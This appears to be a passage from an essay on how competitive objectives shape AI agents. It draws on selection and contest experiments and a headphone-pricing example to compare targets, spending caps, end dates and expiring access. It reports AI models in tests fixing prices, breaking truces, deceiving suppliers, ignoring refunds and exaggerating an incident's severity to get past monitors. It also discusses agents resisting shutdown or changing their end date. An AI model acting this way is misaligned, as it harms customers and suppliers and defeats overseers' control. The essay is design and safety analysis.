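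El and Zou trained their models in a single pass, so their study, like the bidding experiment, gives little evidence of what happens when the loop keeps running. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) ran 100 rounds of replacement with agents based on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model.

The agents ran 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A barley farm had to trade with a hops farm to make beer, and each agent then decided how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round 40 farms closed, and existing agents received new farms with a probability proportional to their investment. A new farm inherited its parent's constitution, a short list of written principles. The agents also revised their constitutions after each round.

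All the agents started with a principle of returning at least half of their beer to humans, and their constitutions contained no instruction to beat other farms. Over the whole run, they sent humans only 14% of their beer. The share rose to 22% when agents also started with a rule against trading with farms that did not commit to sharing, and to 27% when they also refused to trade with farms that were not selective about their own partners. With this stricter rule, so many trades failed that humans received hardly any more beer in total. By the last 20 rounds, the share was about 6% in all three versions.

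Selection can work quickly. Suppose 99 farms send half their beer to humans, one sends none, every trade succeeds, and all farms brew the same amount. The selfish farm invests twice as much as each of the others, so it wins new farms at twice their rate. If 40% of farms change hands each round, selfish farms are expected to be in the majority after 15 rounds.

In the simulation, the change was less abrupt. Many agents weakened their promise to humans or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best. The constitution was also the agents' only memory and had a limited length, so some of the drift may come from these revisions. All three versions gave more farms to agents that invested more, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of selection.

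### When selection makes competition milder

*Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) found that selection made people compete less hard. Groups of four students repeatedly competed for a prize of 100, which the computer divided in proportion to what each had invested. After each round, there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one player. In half of the sessions the newcomer replaced that round's lowest earner, and in the other half the computer chose the player at random. Players earned more by staying longer, and they knew which rule applied.

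In theory, selection should make the players invest more. Players who maximise their own profit should invest 18.75 each, while players who maximise their earnings relative to the others should invest 25. The table shows why selection favours investing 25.

| One player invests | The other three each invest | That player's profit | Each other player's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
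| 25 | 18.75 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 18.75 | 25 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 25 | −5.2 | −3.3 |

The move in the second row is the spite that Leininger described, and it means another player has to leave. Once the others invest 25, a player who invests more or less than that comes last. Duffy and colleagues also prove that a player who invests 25 earns at least the average of the other three, whatever they do, and so can come last only in a tie.

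From the fourth replacement cycle onwards, people under selection invested an average of 25.0, against 27.7 when the computer removed players at random. Their investments also varied less, with a standard deviation of 10.9 instead of 19.0. The difference in averages is not statistically significant when the first three cycles are included. Duffy and colleagues excluded those cycles because most of the original players should still have been in the game then, so selection had had little time to act.

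Selection lowered average spending because people overspent so much without it, as they usually do in these contests, but it did not bring investment down to the profit-maximising level. A group that invests 25 each spends the whole prize, so the players only broke even.

Duffy and colleagues attribute the change mainly to which players stayed. Newcomers behaved much the same under both rules. Under selection, 39% of players left at their first replacement event, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In their first cycle, players who lasted invested on average 9 points away from 25, against 18.5 points for those who soon left. The survivors also moved a little closer to 25 with practice. Selection could therefore have had much of this effect even if players had not known about it.

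Whether the result should carry over to artificial agents depends mostly on what the selection rewards. Duffy and colleagues removed players for low profit. Because profit subtracts the cost of competing, an agent that spent its whole budget to win would soon have been removed. If they had removed the player with the smallest share of the prize, investing more would always have been safer, and only the budget of 100 would have limited spending. A Go program's record, a client's choice of bidder and an audience's vote all resemble that second rule, because none reflects what the winner spent or whether it lied.

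The effect of selection on profit also depends on where agents start. Agents that calculate their best reply correctly would start by investing 18.75, and selection would push them up to 25. The increase is smaller with more players. For n players, selection raises investment to n/(n − 1) times the profit-maximising level, which is double for two players, a third more for four and 1% more for a hundred.

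Artificial agents are also replaced differently. In the experiment, newcomers came from the same pool of students regardless of how earlier rounds had gone, and their mistakes helped the experienced players survive. A developer can replace a losing agent with a copy of the winner or a version designed to beat it. Harris (2026) models self-designing AI systems whose changes are strongly directed, unlike the random mutations in biology. Improvements could then come much faster than in Duffy's groups, and selection on profit would moderate spending only if developers kept counting that spending as a cost.

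## Writing competitive objectives for AI agents

Suppose a company sells headphones online and lets an agent control its prices, advertising and supplier contracts, with the instruction "stay ahead of our competitors' prices and market share". Staying ahead on price presumably means charging less. The company has one competitor, and each month 1,000 customers buy a pair from whichever company is cheaper. Each pair costs 60 to supply. While both companies charge 100, they split the customers and each make a profit of 20,000 a month.

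The agent can get ahead by charging 99. If the competitor's agent has the same instruction, it will charge 98, and neither agent has a reason to stop at 60. An agent that charges 50 while its competitor charges more follows its instruction perfectly and gets every customer, but it loses 10,000 a month.

Developers already give agents objectives like this, though usually about profit. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The model was told to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it was given no target or end date. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, AI systems invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The stakes have been low so far. Eight of the businesses on the benchmark's page had made 11 sales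 and lost $1,142 between them.

### Paying the agent for its own result

The company could start by changing the instruction to "make as much profit as you can from headphones". The agent would then never sell below 60. It would also gain nothing when the competitor suffers harm that brings the company no customers, such as a flood at the competitor's head office. Some models in Kanchi's release experiment interfered with a rival far more often when their reward was comparative.

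Harming the competitor is still profitable when it brings in customers. If the competitor's website goes down for a month, the company sells 1,000 pairs and makes 40,000 instead of 20,000, so the agent has a reason to cause an outage.

Unlike the old objective, the new one also gives the agent a reason to collude. Two agents rewarded for their lead over each other gain nothing by raising prices together, because the gap between them stays at zero. If they are rewarded for profit instead, each makes 30,000 when both charge 120 and the customers keep buying.

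Andon Labs has seen collusion and other misconduct in its simulations of vending machine businesses. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a business alone for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), they were told to make more money than the other models. Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces with its rivals. At one point it recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later proposed splitting up the products or setting minimum prices.

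Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. That plan would raise the model's balance, so it would help the model meet its objective under either version of the headphone instruction.

Newer models have stopped colluding in these tests but are still dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each model and four games in which the three competed. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The suppliers were not rivals, so a model has a reason to cheat them whether its objective is to finish ahead of the others or just to make more money.

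### Replacing the lead with a target

If a company tells its agent to make "as much profit as you can", the agent never reaches a point where it has done enough. The company could instead ask it to "sell 400 pairs a month at 80 or more". If a competitor's agent had the same target, both could meet it in a market of 1,000 customers.

A fixed number does not always make an objective absolute. Two companies cannot both "hold 60% of the market," and an agent can get closer to that goal by making its competitor sell less. Two agents can both meet the target of selling 400 pairs a month if there are enough customers, but they become rivals again if demand falls to 600 pairs.

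Even with a fixed target, an agent that maximises its probability of success has a reason to keep making success more certain. Suppose it has a 40% chance of missing the target, and every 1,000 it spends on advertising halves that chance. It would never have a reason to stop spending. Adding "a 95% chance is enough" to the objective would let it stop after 3,000, unless the competitor's agent is advertising to the same customers.

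### Counting the costs

The company can tell the agent what hitting the target is worth. If it is worth 15,000 and each 1,000 of advertising halves the chance of missing, which starts at 40%, then the first 1,000 is worth 3,000, the second 1,500 and the third 750. The third is worth less than it costs, so the agent stops after spending 2,000 and accepts a 10% chance of missing.

The agent can weigh damage in the same way if the company sets a penalty for it, such as 200 for every customer who waits more than a week for a refund. However, the agent loses nothing for damage the company forgets to penalize. If the company learns about the damage only from the agent's reports, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to hide it.

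In the Arena tests, refunds cost the models money and earned them no reward. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, and in one run reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. The models could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and led to no action. The article advises companies to treat an agent's objective as a control document, with explicit bans on false claims to suppliers, price coordination and refusing valid refunds.

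Unlike a price on a harm, such a ban doesn't let the agent decide that a large enough gain justifies breaking it. Bans are also the better choice when the company can't say what a harm is worth, or when the harm is illegal. Opus 5's behaviour suggests that it helps to name both the practice and closely related ones, since a model may avoid a formal price agreement but propose dividing up the products instead.

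### Limits on spending

A spending cap is simpler than a price, but it does nothing if it is too high. In a raffle for a prize of 10, two agents maximising profit spend 2.5 each. A cap of 3 doesn't change that, but a cap of 1 raises each one's expected profit from 2.5 to 4. Caps matter more for agents told only to win, which spend whatever they are allowed. If each has a budget of 100, a cap of 3 cuts their spending by 97%.

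Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt*, tested caps in a contest where leads compound. Groups of three people played a game modelled on politics, with an 87.5% chance of another round after each one, or eight rounds on average. Every round had two stages:

1. Each player chose whether to cooperate. Not cooperating paid a safe 60 points. When the three had equal power, cooperating paid 110 if everyone did it, 50 if one other player did, and 40 if nobody else did.
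2. Each player could spend some of those points on a contest for power, which determined how the players divided the gains from cooperation in the next round.

A player's power in the next round was proportional to their current power multiplied by their spending, so small differences could grow quickly. If two players with equal power spend 20 and 10, the first ends up with 67% of the power. If they spend 20 and 10 again, that rises to 80%, and after another such round to 89%. If the second player then matches the first's spending, the split stays at 89% to 11%. A player with so little power gains little from cooperating and may stop, which ruins the gains for everybody.

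Rosokha and colleagues showed that a low enough cap on spending for power prevents this. Their model assumes that players respond to what the others did last time. A model of players who plan far ahead would not give a clear prediction, because such players could sustain cooperation through threats even without a cap. With the values in the experiment, the paper's formula implies that three equal players who cooperate would each want to spend about 42 points on power, so a cap of 50 changes nothing. Under a cap of 10, everybody spends 10, nobody can pull ahead, and cooperation by all three is stable.

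They tested a cap of 10, a cap of 50 and no cap, with 48 people in each condition. Each person played up to 20 games, and the caps applied from the sixth game onward. The table gives the results from those later games.

| Cap | Players who cooperated | Players who cooperated again after everyone had |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 97% |
| 50 | 37% | 86% |
| None | 29% | 80% |

The difference between a cap of 50 and no cap could easily be chance. Before the caps took effect, cooperation was similar in all three conditions, between 43% and 52%. The evidence is limited because each condition had only four sessions and the sessions without a cap took place a year before the others.

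Compared with having no cap, the low cap reduced spending in the first round by about 7 points, but there was no difference in average spending over all rounds after controlling for the players' backgrounds and experience. Without a low cap, people spent heavily at the start, power became unequal, cooperation collapsed and spending then fell. The low cap helped by stopping anybody from building an early lead. For an agent in a market where advantages accumulate, this suggests limiting how much it can spend in any short period, since a yearly limit would let it spend everything at the start of the year.

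In a fourth condition, each group voted before every game on whether to have a cap. If a majority wanted one, the cap was set at the median of the three proposals. Support for caps grew, and the average cap fell from 26.2 to 0.4 points. Groups that chose a cap cooperated 63% of the time, compared with 27% for groups that did not. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table, because groups that voted for a cap may have been more cooperative anyway.

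### Meeting the cap by harming the rival

The players in that experiment could gain power only by spending points, and the cap covered all of their spending. An agent in a real market can gain power in other ways. Suppose two agents in the raffle each have a cap of 1, and one finds a free way to destroy half of the other's ticket. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. To get the same improvement honestly, it would have to buy two tickets, and the cap forbids that. A tight cap therefore makes sabotage more tempting for an agent that still wants to win.

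The company can ban sabotage, but bans have gaps too. In a second environment that Kanchi built, two agents each had to resolve a security incident by a deadline. Both needed the same slot for urgent cases, but there was time for both to finish. Kanchi tested two defences, a program that checked which agent each incident belonged to and a second model that reviewed every action before it took effect. Each defence blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident. Runs in which the other agent missed a deadline it could have met fell from 15 of 40 in one comparison and 14 of 40 in the other to at most 1 of 40.

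Neither defence could detect an agent exaggerating how serious its incident was. Urgent cases went first, so an agent that exaggerated could take the slot without touching anything the other agent owned. The headphone agent could similarly reserve a supplier's whole stock of a component it doesn't need. It might stay under its spending cap, since reservations are often free, and break no rule about competitors' systems. To prevent this, the company has to check how the agent's actions affect others as well as which accounts and systems it uses.

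### Setting an end date

The objective "Sell 400 pairs a month at 80 or more until 31 December" gives the agent no credit for anything that happens after that date. The agent therefore has no reason to pay for a warehouse that will take three years to recover its cost, or to drive the competitor out of business to make next year easier.

The date also removes reasons to behave well. The agent loses nothing if suppliers refuse to deal with the company in January, or if customers discover then that their headphones break after six months. All the Vending-Bench models had a one-year limit, after which suppliers' trust was worth nothing to them. That might have contributed to the cheating, although they had plenty of reason to cheat well before the end.

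The company could add the value of its stock and customer relationships on 31 December to the agent's score. This protects them, but it makes the score depend on the future again. If the company values each customer at what they will spend over the next ten years, the agent has a reason to lock customers in for ten years. Minimum standards avoid this. The company could require the agent to leave at least a month's stock and no unpaid invoices, with no credit for leaving more.

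A deadline can also lead an agent to gamble. Suppose that on 30 December the agent has sold 300 pairs and needs to sell 100 more. Ordinary advertising would sell 60. Promising everyone next-day delivery would sell 100, but the warehouse has only a one in ten chance of managing it, and if it fails, the company has to cancel the orders. If only reaching 400 counts, advertising is certain to fail and the promise works one time in ten, so the agent makes a promise the company probably can't keep.

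Giving credit for partial success removes this incentive. If the score is the percentage of the target sold, up to 100%, advertising earns 90%, while the gamble earns 77.5% on average. Partial credit is harder to give when the objective is to finish ahead of a rival, because a close second still counts as losing. This can be dangerous with language models. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

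### An announced date or a random stop

The company could keep the end secret or leave it to chance, so that the agent never knows it is in the last month and cannot save a betrayal or a gamble for when nobody can respond. In Chupilkin's game, announcing the end made Claude Sonnet far more aggressive but hardly affected GPT-5, so hiding the end may matter much more for some models than for others.

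The drawback of a random stop is that a lasting lead keeps its value to the agent for as long as the contest continues. Suppose the leader in a market earns 10 a month and the follower nothing, and each month there is a 10% chance that the lead changes hands. The table shows how much the leader would gain by making its lead permanent if the agent knows the contest lasts ten months, and if the contest has a 10% chance of stopping after each month, which also gives ten months on average. Earnings in every month count equally.

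| Month | Ten months, announced | 10% chance of stopping after each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 | 32.1 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 32.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 32.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 32.1 |

The leader's reason to buy up suppliers or ruin its competitor fades over the year if the end date is announced, but stays the same if the contest stops at random. A company worried about an agent accumulating power should therefore prefer an announced date, while one worried about last-minute betrayal should prefer a random stop. Hiding the end also makes tacit collusion between profit-seeking agents easier, which is another reason to announce a date in markets where collusion would raise prices for customers.

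A random stop can also give the agent a reason to interfere with being stopped. An agent that wants to sell headphones for as long as it is running gains by preventing the stop, whereas one that wants to sell headphones until 31 December gains nothing from running in January. The company can avoid most of this problem by choosing a random end date in advance, keeping it secret and telling the agent that sales after that date don't count, so the agent gains nothing by running longer. The agent could still gain by changing the date, or by finding it out and planning around it, so the company has to store the date where the agent can't read or change it.

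Scoring the average over the whole year is a simpler way to reduce last-minute gambles while keeping an announced date. December then makes up only a twelfth of the result. An agent could still gamble in January to win a lasting advantage, a problem that resets address.

### Resetting advantages

An agent has less reason to fight early for an advantage that ends sooner. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, people spent about 60% more in later matches when winners could keep some of their tickets. The headphone company could give the agent the same advertising budget every month, regardless of the previous month's results, and forbid it to sign customers up for more than a month.

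The company will not want to reset everything. Competitors would take any loyal customers it gave up, and an agent that forgot everything each month would be worse at its job. The company can limit the advantages that the agent controls, such as money, data and computing power, but most of the company's own position will carry over.

Resets give the leader a strong reason to get around them, since an insecure leader gains the most from making its lead permanent. The headphone agent might persuade customers to set up automatic monthly orders that are hard to cancel, which would follow the rule about contracts but defeat its purpose. The company would do better to require that customers can leave easily than to ban particular kinds of contract.

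### What happens when the task ends

After 31 December the agent has no reason to keep its advertising accounts or to give them up. Price-matching programs it has started may keep running, and other agents it has hired may keep working.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope that covers what the agent may do, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must ask for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must work within the same scope and obey requests to stop. The agent may not acquire resources, deceive people or start new agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise it.

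OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention these rules. These rules describe intended behaviour, and according to the 2025 text, OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it.

The ban on unauthorised resource acquisition is more useful here than the same document's rule against models pursuing self-preservation or resources as ends in themselves. That rule lets a model consider these things when they are strictly a means of carrying out its instructions. Omohundro's chess robot seeks money and survival only because they help it play chess, so the rule would not stop it.

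Letting an agent's authority expire is safer than relying on the agent to hand it back. If its passwords and payment cards stop working on 31 December, its access ends without its cooperation. Carlsmith calls this controlling an agent's options, as distinct from its incentives, and compares it to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. This approach works only if the agent cannot get around the restriction, and Carlsmith notes that a contractor who was better at hacking might get into the account anyway.

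An agent whose access will expire can still make commitments that last beyond the end date, such as a two-year supply contract signed on 30 December. The company can require approval for such commitments. It should also say what happens to unspent money. If that money disappears at the end and only sales count, the agent has a reason to spend all of it.

The original instruction has become something like: "Until 31 December, sell 400 pairs a month at 80 or more, with partial credit below that. Spend up to 2,000 a month on advertising, and return what you don't need. Do not mislead customers or suppliers, agree prices or divide products with competitors, or do anything whose main effect is to make their work harder. Ask before making any commitment that lasts beyond the end date." This is much longer than "stay ahead", and somebody still has to check whether the agent follows it.

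### When the agent expects another mandate

If the company gives the same agent a new target every January, and the agent cares about later years' scores as well as this year's, the agent will treat the end date as a pause. For example, if each mandate lasts one round, the company renews it 90% of the time, and leading is worth 10 per round, then a permanent lead is worth 100 to the agent instead of 10, the same as in an open-ended rivalry.

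The company could hand each new task to a separate copy of the agent, without the previous copy's notes. This works only if the agent doesn't care how its successor does. The company could also stop basing renewals on results, so that the agent has less reason to cheat to keep its job, but few companies would replace a successful agent with an unsuccessful one. A compromise is to base the decision on a review that includes complaints, spending and broken rules. The agent then has a reason to do well on all of them, but also to make the review look better than it should.

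### Losing to a less restrained competitor

The main objection to finite goals is that a company whose agent has one may lose to a company whose agent does not. An agent with a series of eight-round mandates would never buy a machine that costs 5 and adds half a unit to every later round, because the machine would return at most 3.5 before the mandate ended. A competitor's agent with no end date would get 39.5 from the same machine over 80 rounds. Carlsmith also points out that people will want agents for long-term work, which adds to the pressure to use agents without finite goals.

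A company that caps its spending unilaterally also loses market share and some profit. If one company in the raffle limits itself to 1 ticket, its profit-seeking competitor buys 2.2. The restrained company's chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%, but its expected profit falls only from 2.5 to 2.2 because it also spends less.

A competitor told only to win, with a budget of 100, is a harder case. The restrained company has almost no chance against it, but removing the company's cap would not help much, because matching the competitor means spending 100 for an even chance of winning a prize worth 10. The company does better to let the competitor have the prize. But if the winner keeps the lead permanently, that lead could be worth 1,000 to a patient company, and spending 100 for an even chance of getting it would be worthwhile. The objection is therefore strongest where leads last.

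Vending-Bench results are mixed on whether good conduct reduces an agent's earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier versions, showed none of their deceptive behaviour and earned less. But in the Arena tests that TechRepublic describes, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds, about 77 times as much as Opus 5, and still won. These comparisons are between different models with the same time limit, so they don't show whether a finite goal reduces earnings.

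One reply is that people can renew finite mandates. The company can keep "stay ahead" as its own aim and give agents a series of limited tasks that serve it. An agent with an eight-round mandate won't buy the machine on its own initiative, but a manager planning 80 rounds ahead can tell it to. Carlsmith points out that systems with short-term goals can also draw up long-term plans for people to approve. OpenAI treats its own mission this way. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

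However, human involvement takes time, and competition pushes companies to remove it. If a review takes one round and the agent waits for it after every eight rounds of work, the company loses a ninth of the agent's working time. A competitor that skips the reviews gains that advantage every time. Carlsmith expects competitive pressure to push companies towards automating their long-term aims more and more fully. A company may also keep the reviews but approve everything. According to OpenAI's rules, asking for too many confirmations can train users to accept them automatically. Similarly, an end date doesn't limit the agent if somebody always extends it without looking.

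The reply seems right for a company selling headphones, where a manager can review the year's plan in an afternoon and a slow decision does little harm. It is weaker where decisions matter within minutes or an early lead is hard to reverse, because each delay then does more harm and managers are most tempted to skip the review. In those markets, limits on every competitor would help more than one company's restraint. In the raffle, a cap of 1 on both companies leaves each better off than no cap, and groups in the Purdue experiment increasingly voted for such caps. Competing companies usually can't agree on limits among themselves without risking a cartel, so a regulator would probably have to set them.

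| Design choice | Incentive removed | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the agent's own profit instead of its lead | Harming a competitor when this brings in nothing | Taking its customers by harming it, fixing prices, cheating suppliers |
| Set a fixed sales target | Matching every move the competitor makes | Spending more to be surer of success, or fighting over too few customers |
| Count spending and damage as costs | Spending more than the result is worth | Causing harm that has no price, or hiding harm that does |
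| Cap spending in each period | Outspending the competitor to get an early lead | Free ways of harming it, and normal overspending if the cap is too high |
| Announce an end date | Building up power that pays off only later | Running down stock and goodwill, gambling at the end |
| Give partial credit and average over the year | Desperate gambles in the last month | Early gambles whose gains last |
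| Stop at random | Saving a betrayal for the last round | Securing a permanent lead, interfering with the stop |
| Reset advantages between rounds | Fighting hard for an early lead | Getting around the reset |
| Make access expire with the task | Keeping money and accounts afterwards | Making commitments that outlast the task |
| Give each new task to a fresh agent | Competing now for an advantage in its own next mandate | Helping a successor, if the agent cares about it |
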